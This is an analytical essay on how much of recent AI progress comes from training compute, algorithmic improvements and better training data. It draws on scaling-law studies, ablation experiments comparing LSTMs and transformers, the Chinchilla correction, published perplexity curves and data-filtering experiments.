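C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Multiplying by 5,000 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the time the report came out, a year after GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure is about 40 times that threshold.

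OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. For 16 proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates parameter and token counts, and they acknowledge that its figures are very uncertain. GPT-4.5 has a negative individual term in their results, meaning that it scored far below what its estimated compute would predict. Compared with Llama 2, the shortfall is equivalent to using only about 1/44 of that compute effectively. OpenAI may have trained the model inefficiently, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same result.

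The broad conclusion can hold even if the compute estimate is far off. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute (4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and everything else in the equation stayed the same, compute would still contribute 2.1 of the 2.5.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures and say that compute remained the main driver. In that version, the best model in the last period is DeepSeek's V3, which they list at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 80 times as much as Llama 2. That figure is too high. It is about 6 times the product of V3's 671 billion parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, but V3 activates only 37 billion parameters for each token. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around four times as much as Llama 2.

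V3 scored 73.2% and Llama 2 scored 30.2%, a gain of about 1.8 in log-odds. The published table gives 2.5, apparently by mistake, and its components add up to only 1.2. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 0.79, so four times the compute adds less than 0.5, or about a quarter of the gain. Better algorithms and data must have supplied most of the rest.

OpenAI and DeepSeek improved on Llama 2 at about the same time but in very different ways. OpenAI used much more compute and got the higher score, 84.6%. DeepSeek achieved most of that improvement with a small fraction of the compute. So the 80–90% figure describes how one company reached the top of one test, and shouldn't be treated as a general law of the frontier. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute the models use while answering. When the researchers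 added these models back, compute became less important at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

The result is different below the frontier. To reach a modest score of 15%, a major developer needed 10^23.1 FLOP at the start of 2023 and later only 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction is almost 8,000-fold.

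Some of that saving is only apparent. The later model is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what remained on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as its teacher. The listed compute matches the retraining alone, so it seems to leave out the much larger amount used to train the original. Nvidia needed little additional compute to make a good small model because it had already trained a large one, and a developer starting from nothing would need more.

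### How fast does software improve?

Other researchers have tried to measure the yearly rate of software progress directly. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, later surveyed these estimates for Epoch AI. The estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars.

Some researchers choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. There are often only a handful of such models, and the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in the compute needed each year. Others fit a statistical formula to many models, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024. That uses more evidence, but the estimate depends on the formula being right.

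Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he says these numbers might easily change. From a simple comparison of two models, he calculates a rate nearer the lower end, 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, an older and easier version of the test that Mertens and colleagues used.

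Even if these estimates used perfect data, they would share a weakness: compute and software improved together. Imagine that capability depends on compute and on time,

capability = p × log C + q × t

where p is the effect of compute and q the yearly effect of better software. If every developer multiplies its compute by the same factor each year, log C equals g × t for some constant g, and

capability = (p × g + q) × t

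We can then estimate only the sum in the brackets from the historical record. A large p with a small q fits the record just as well as a small p with a large q, and collecting more models of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. Economists call this an identification problem, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged it in 2024.

To separate the two effects, researchers need models that depart from the trend, such as a small model released late. But developers don't choose these models at random. They often make a small late model by distilling a large one, as Nvidia did with Minitron, and its low compute then makes software progress look greater than it was. A very large model can have the opposite effect if its developer rushed a single expensive run and had no chance to refine it.

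Differences between developers add another bias. In a later paper, Ho assumed that software quality depended only on the date. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best software, for instance, a formula without a term for the developer will count some of the software's effect as an effect of the chips. Whitfill argued that such biases could go either way, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than in Ho's paper. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

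Mertens and colleagues do include a term for the developer, which removes part of this bias. Their 7.5-fold shared gain is a little over 3-fold a year, close to the 2.7-fold in the 2024 study, even though the two studies cover different periods and use different kinds of test. The agreement is encouraging, but the annual figure has the same weaknesses as the 7.5-fold figure and excludes progress that stayed inside one company.

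Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A network that activates only some of its parameters for each token might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 75% in a run of 10²⁵. A company that adopted this design early and then scaled up would see its efficiency gain rise from 1.1-fold to 4-fold without inventing anything new. Most studies would count the improvement as software progress, even though the company got it by buying chips. With improvements like this, compute and algorithms each make the other more valuable, so the gain can't be fully divided between them.

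### What OpenAI's perplexity figures add

Public studies are also limited because the leading companies stopped disclosing how they train their models. In November 2026, OpenAI published some of this information in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post gives the pretraining results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text. That text was OpenAI's internal program code, which the company kept out of the training data so that no model could have memorised it.

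Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln p over all the tokens

This is the same quantity as the error L in the scaling laws. It is 0 for a model that is always certain and right. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

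These small improvements in score came with very large changes in what the models could do, and OpenAI could not have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The lowest possible score on this text is also unknown, and a small improvement may matter more as models get closer to it.

Perplexity is a useful measure because it separates pretraining from what comes after. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. This fits SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built several generations of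 models on GPT-4o. Shares calculated from pretraining error, like those in the 2024 study, would therefore miss most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

Part of the flat stretch might be an illusion. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so a better model can get the same score per token. Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it himself. However, OpenAI concedes that code is a poor test for its oldest models, which had seen little of it.

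Pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining could still improve.

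But the chart cannot show whether the improvement came from compute, data or algorithms, because each of them lowers perplexity and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute each model used. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, forum writer gw (2026) uses public information to add detail to this account, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that, once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute at almost the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model released around the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition together.

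If that is right, the sudden drop can be explained without a sudden discovery. OpenAI would have made many improvements that didn't show until a larger training run combined them, and nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the larger run and how much from the improvements. If outsiders knew each model's training compute, they could begin to separate the two by comparing models that used similar amounts.

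Anthropic soon followed OpenAI's example. In December 2026, its co-founder Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI, published the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining error does not depend on reinforcement learning and calls this error an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Nobody can yet put the two companies' curves on one scale, because developers use different test texts and training data.

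METR had more evidence in a separate study of Anthropic, spending eleven weeks examining confidential research and the results of unreleased models. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, a news report, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was convinced that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up and notes that some key evidence was redacted, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.

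METR's conclusion is about the acceleration in progress. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at the old rate, it presumably kept contributing at the old rate, and something else caused the acceleration. METR thinks that AI systems helping with the research were probably responsible for most of it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread that is still running, suggests a more ordinary cause: progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when OpenAI introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later.

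## Is algorithmic progress many small improvements or a few large ones?

Statistical studies can estimate how much compute better methods have saved, but they do not identify which methods are responsible. A more direct approach is to train models with old and new methods and compare them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' formula implies for language models from 2012 to 2023. They traced most of the gain they could account for to a single invention, the transformer. But its advantage over older networks was modest in small training runs and grew with compute.

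### Swapping one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component of a model. They replaced a newer component of a modern transformer with an older one, retrained the model, which had only 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
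|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each attention step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each parameter | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a rule for each artificial neuron's output | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
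| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency on its own, and together they improved it less than their separate gains suggest. The team reverted four components at once to make a "Retro" transformer resembling the 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. For the full change from a pre-transformer network to the modern transformer, the same method predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the team measured 7.9-fold.

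Gundlach and colleagues think the reason is that the parts of a network are suited to one another. An old component may do worse in a modern network than in the kind it was designed for, so swapping it in alone can overstate the benefit of its replacement. AdamW, for instance, clearly helps transformers, yet most of the best older networks used simpler optimisers. Multiplying the gains from a list of published improvements could therefore overstate progress. Ten changes that each give a 1.2-fold gain would multiply to 6.2-fold, but a developer who adopted all ten might get much less.

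The team compared very weak models, with an error of 5.3, which means they typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.5%. The results also depend on how one reads the training curves. The figures of 1.33 for the later refinements and 7.9 for the total gain come from smooth curves fitted through many runs, while individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9. Dividing the total by the gain from refinements leaves about 6 or about 2.2 for the original switch to the transformer. Based on the individual runs, the later refinements contributed slightly more than the transformer did. Either way, the total gain was less than tenfold, far below 22,000-fold.

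### How a gain can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some improvements help more in larger training runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading recurrent design for language before 2017. Learned switches called gates control what an LSTM stores in its running summary, what it discards and what it uses for the next prediction.

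The team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and tuned both in the same way. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each model's error and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. To reach an error of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77. (The team compares this with a 60-fold gain that it attributes to Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate was in fact about 7.)

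The modern and Retro transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at almost the same rate, so the later refinements seem to help about as much in a large training run as in a small one. Models trained with different optimisers also improved at almost the same rate as each other.

A short derivation shows why one gain stays constant and another grows. Suppose that, above the floor, the old method's error falls with compute C as aC^(−α) and the new method's as bC^(−β). The constants a and b set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how fast the error falls. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same error with a smaller amount C′, where

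bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

and the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the exponent of C is positive and the gain grows with C as long as both curves hold.

Suppose, using invented values, that α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, and that both methods have an error of 4 above the floor at 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much compute, the old method's error above the floor is 4 × (10⁵)^(−0.08), or about 1.6. The new method reaches that error with 10¹⁹ FLOP, so its gain is 10. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the old method's error is about 0.63, which the new method reaches with 10²³ FLOP, so the gain is 100. The gain grows with compute because the exponents differ slightly, even though neither method has changed.

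The gain also depends on whether C is the old method's compute or the new method's. In this example, the gain at 10²³ FLOP is about 40 if the old method uses that amount and 100 if the new method does. The totals that Gundlach and colleagues report match their fitted curves only if C is the compute of the new method, the transformer. That choice is reasonable for estimating past progress, since the large language models of 2023 were transformers, but it gives the larger number.

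### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The second improvement that grew with scale corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

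Gundlach and colleagues summarise later work that traced Kaplan's error to three causes. His team used small models, did not count the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers, and gave every run the same warm-up, the opening phase in which the training steps gradually get larger.

The scaling law that DeepMind fitted in 2022 shows what the mistake cost. GPT-3's penalties for limited size and limited data come to about 0.31 in total. A model with less than a tenth of the parameters (15 billion) and four times the text (1.2 trillion tokens) has penalties of about 0.14 and 0.17, which also add up to 0.31. But it needs only

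C ≈ 6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP,

about a third of GPT-3's compute. The better balance is therefore worth roughly a threefold gain at this scale, although the exact figure depends on the formula's disputed constants.

Kaplan's rule makes models too large relative to Chinchilla's, by another factor of 1.7 for each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect on efficiency instead of training models to measure it. As compute grows, the efficiency gap between the two rules narrows within the range Kaplan studied and widens beyond it. Switching to Chinchilla's rule gives a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels, and the gain stays below tenfold across much of the range that developers now use. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, which nobody can confirm for many models.

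*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay of February 2026, suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts the correction among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. A developer who already balances model size and data properly can't get the same gain again.

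### What adds up to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results by extending their curves to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

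"Everything else" is roughly the 1.33-fold gain of the modern transformer over the Retro one, multiplied by a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs. These designs split a network into many sub-networks (experts) and use only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold figure from other papers because such designs are hard to test in tiny models.

The table's total of 3,360 covers about 81% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a factor of 6.5 to explain. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements that nobody tested could account for some of it. There may also be no gap, because Whitfill's criticism of the statistical estimates could lower them by about a factor of ten. The gain would then be about 2,200-fold, less than the table's total. The two approaches agree only roughly, and both depend on extrapolation.

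The 12% share for "everything else" is probably too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two later papers in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. If we use 7 instead of 2 for this gain, the total rises to almost 12,000 and the transformer's share falls from 72% to about 63%, so progress would depend more on scale and less on one idea.

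### The same models can show rapid progress or none

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design but use increasing amounts of compute, in line with the historical trend. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because each increase in compute widens the transformer's lead. The team assumes that the models' gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, is a constant factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

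The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the 63% annual gain implies that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.35, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large.

Both growth rates are correct, but they have different uses. A historian can use the first to estimate how much worse off developers would be with LSTMs. A company that already trains transformers and hopes for cheaper models next year needs the second, which would be zero if nobody invented anything else. Using the first rate to forecast the second could mislead the company.

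This might have happened with the 22,000-fold estimate. Budgets grew throughout the period, so some of the progress that Ho and colleagues' formula attributes to time could be the growing benefit of a switch developers had already made. A commenter on the forum essay objected that the 2024 study included many models of different sizes from after 2018, so it should in principle have been possible to tell from the statistics if later transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. But he added that compute and time were so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

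Ho has since written, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few changes that matter more at higher compute. Few other studies can check this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, acknowledges that the compute needed for a given capability could fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. The researchers had too little data to test this, so they assumed the rate was the same at every scale.

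### How far the numbers can be trusted

The extrapolation covers a roughly 50,000-fold increase in compute. The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by C ≈ 6ND. The 2023 comparison is at roughly 10²² FLOP, still far below what GPT-3 used in 2020. Nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check whether the gap between the LSTM and transformer curves keeps growing at the same rate.

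The estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* changed substantially between versions. The first version gave a total gain of 6,930, which still appears in the abstract listed by ICML. The smaller factors, 3.7 and 2.6, have not changed, but the first version put the step from LSTM to transformer at 725 instead of 352. Between the versions, the team increased the size of its largest LSTM from 11.2 million to 20.5 million parameters. The measured gaps at small scale grew slightly, from 6.3 to 7.9 and from 26 to 29, but the extrapolated gain halved because the fitted curves now separate more slowly. In the team's sensitivity tests, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in every test, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total.

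Better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap further. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer design because it beat a two-layer one at the smallest and largest sizes they tried. But they found very little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers. In a similar case, many researchers believed that plain gradient descent was inherently much worse than Adam (the optimiser that AdamW is based on) for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

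The experiments also did not compare training datasets, so the 3,360-fold total excludes gains from better data. A measure based on FLOPs also misses changes that make a large run possible. Several of the refinements that saved almost no compute made training more stable, and other inventions let thousands of chips share the work. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the transformer's attention step, can cut training time considerably without removing any of the calculations that researchers count. Most of these changes are the kind of incremental engineering that Hanson had in mind, and they count for little or nothing in the table.

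The team also did not test every improvement in the design itself. A commenter on the forum essay listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the paper leaves out, including Muon, an optimiser that he thought could double efficiency on its own. A co-author of the paper replied that they knew about these innovations but had set out to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023. The essay's author had estimated that core training methods, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, had improved 3- to 5-fold since 2018. After the comments, the essay's author raised the estimate to perhaps 10-fold, or about 30% a year.

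In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. The forum essay divides the saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 2.5-fold from using the chips more efficiently and 5-fold from better learning algorithms. The author, who does not specialize in training language models, chose these factors to show that his account was plausible, and did not measure them separately. But a fivefold gain from algorithms at this small scale would fit the ablations reasonably well.

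Other evidence from after 2023 is much harder to reconcile with slow progress in small models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, among models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an earlier level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This estimate includes post-training and covers a period when developers made many small models by distilling large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured only pretraining error, so both findings could be right. Core designs may have improved slowly for small models while those models got much better for other reasons.

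### A breakthrough that needed compute

This work gives some support to people who expect decisive breakthroughs. One change in design accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain, while years of refinements to the same design added almost nothing that the ablations could detect. A 352-fold gain equals a little over four years of growth in compute at 4.1-fold a year, so developers who had never found the transformer might have matched 2023's typical models around 2027. It would probably have taken them longer, because LSTMs also use graphics chips poorly, which a count of FLOPs doesn't show.

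But someone with the idea and a small computer could not have gotten most of the 352-fold gain. At the scale of the ablations, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer gave about a 6-fold gain. That is less than a third of the 352-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, and the rest appeared only as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones. The mind on a desktop computer that Yudkowsky describes would instead require an idea that works best when compute is scarce.

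Scale also affects who can recognise a good idea. A sixfold gain in a tiny model is easy to notice, but a future invention might look useless or even harmful at that size and become valuable only in large runs, so a small laboratory could discard it. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed earlier research, ran some small tests, and similarly found that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

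At large scale, the same property makes a breakthrough hard to overlook. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A badly built one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, but whoever tried it would still see the benefit immediately. If so, a large budget partly makes up for a lack of insight, and several well-funded developers are likely to find the same idea at about the same time.

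However, this history may not be a reliable guide to what is possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress favoured large runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because budgets were growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

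## How much of the gain comes from better data?

Neither the statistical studies nor the ablations measured what better data contributes on its own, but developers have changed their data a great deal. In 2019, OpenWebText, a standard public collection of training text, held about 9 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2024, researchers could download 240 trillion tokens and use trained software to pick out the useful ones.

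### How developers improve their data

The simplest way to get more data is to scrape more of the web. Much of the scraped text is spam, duplicated or garbled, so developers also filter it, often with a classifier. This is a small program that learns from two sets of documents, one good and one ordinary, and scores every other page by which set it resembles. Developers can also have a model write or rewrite training text, which is a form of distillation if that model is stronger than the one being trained. For post-training, they pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write problems, worked solutions and marking schemes.

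Reinforcement learning needs environments for a model to act in. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. A typical environment is a working copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the financial data system. The model might have to find the five-year growth rates of several companies, and a grading program checks its figures.

Many of these data improvements also use compute and algorithms. A filter is an algorithm, and synthetic text comes from a model that took compute to train. So the share of the gain credited to data depends partly on how these contributions are classified.

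### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In August 2025, an AI researcher argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. The researcher drew on experience in the field and gave no detailed measurements. The main example is a comparison of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two have almost the same design and training procedure, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

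On this account, Qwen3 was trained heavily on material that resembles test questions, while Llama 2 was trained on a less selective mix of text. Llama 2 might well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that knowledge. Better data therefore means, to a large extent, data that resembles the tasks people care about and measure.

The comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also bigger and so takes more compute to train on. The researcher also accepted that reinforcement learning with checkable answers was a real algorithmic advance, though it depended heavily on its datasets. A fairer test would be to train models with the old and new recipes on both the old and new text, using the same compute each time.

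### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Two researchers published such a test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe covers the network's design, the optimiser, the starting parameter values and the schedule of training steps. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The text collections ran from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a large web collection filtered with much more sophisticated methods.

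They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer throughout, and looked for the best balance of model size and amount of text each time. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Prediction error would have been an unfair measure because some collections are easier to predict than others.

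At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7. When the two gains are added on a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total.

The result depends on what the benchmarks test. Models trained on The Pile, which includes academic papers, patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The experimenters were not surprised, because most of the benchmarks are questions in ordinary English prose. A programming test would probably have ranked the collections differently.

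The runs were also too small to show much benefit from having more text. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP suits a model with about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that. The 12-fold gain therefore comes almost entirely from choosing better text. A larger run might show a larger gain, because it would have to train on OpenWebText repeatedly.

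### Do the two gains multiply?

The experimenters concluded that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

This explained 88% of the variation in scores. The remaining 12% includes both random noise and any interaction between recipe and data.

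If the two gains were independent in terms of compute, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. But when the experimenters changed both at once, the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Even the top of their range, 1.65-fold a year, gives only about 20-fold.

The effects of two improvements can add up in test scores without their compute gains multiplying. Suppose the old model scores 40 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 48 at 10¹⁸ and 52 at 10¹⁹, and each improvement adds 4 points at every budget. With either improvement alone, the model reaches 52 with 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tenfold gain. With both, it reaches 52 at the budget where the old model scores 44. That is about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the joint gain is about 32 instead of 100. The gains would multiply if each tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points, but the old model's scores rise more slowly at larger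 budgets, so the second 4 points save less compute than the first.

The 88% figure also doesn't rule out a substantial overlap between the two kinds of improvement. Suppose the gains built up evenly over the years, scores rose in step with the logarithm of compute, and the overlap was just large enough to reduce 44 to 15. The formula without any interaction would still explain about 97% of the variation, because the overlap matters most in combinations of a new recipe with new text, and few of the 49 are like that.

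Because the two gains overlap, data's share of the credit depends on which change is made first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, switching the text first gives a 12-fold gain and leaves only 1.25-fold for the recipe. Switching the recipe first gives 3.7-fold and leaves about 4-fold for the text. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second, or 72% on average. Data still contributes more than the recipe in these small runs, but the margin is uncertain.

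The experimenters warned against concluding that work on models had mattered little. The joint gain they measured was 1.57-fold a year, well below the estimates of roughly threefold for software progress, partly because tiny runs miss the gains that depend on scale. Like the ablations, the experiment also leaves out work that made large runs possible.

They also expect the choice of text to matter less for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so learning from junk text displaces something useful, while a large one can train on low-quality text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also has a drawback at that scale, because a developer who discards most of the text has to train the model on the rest many times.

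### Filtering at larger scale

Larger runs provide good evidence that filtering still helps. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fixed the training recipe and varied only the text. They started from 240 trillion tokens in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their best method extracted the text from each page more carefully, removed spam and duplicates, and then kept the top 10% of documents by a classifier's score. A very simple classifier beat more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each document was helpful. The choice of good examples used to train the classifier mattered more. It worked best with instructions paired with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The average score on 22 tasks was then 41.0, where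 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered collection:

| Training text | Tokens used | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DataComp-LM's selection | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
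| DataComp-LM's selection | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

The new selection did slightly better than FineWeb-Edu with half as many tokens, and therefore half the compute. So better filtering gave at least a twofold gain in compute efficiency over a strong competitor, in runs several hundred times larger than the largest in the 2026 experiment.

Li and colleagues also make larger claims. Their final model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train. This comparison is weaker evidence about data, because Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal for its size, and the last several trillion probably added little. Meta's training recipe also differed.

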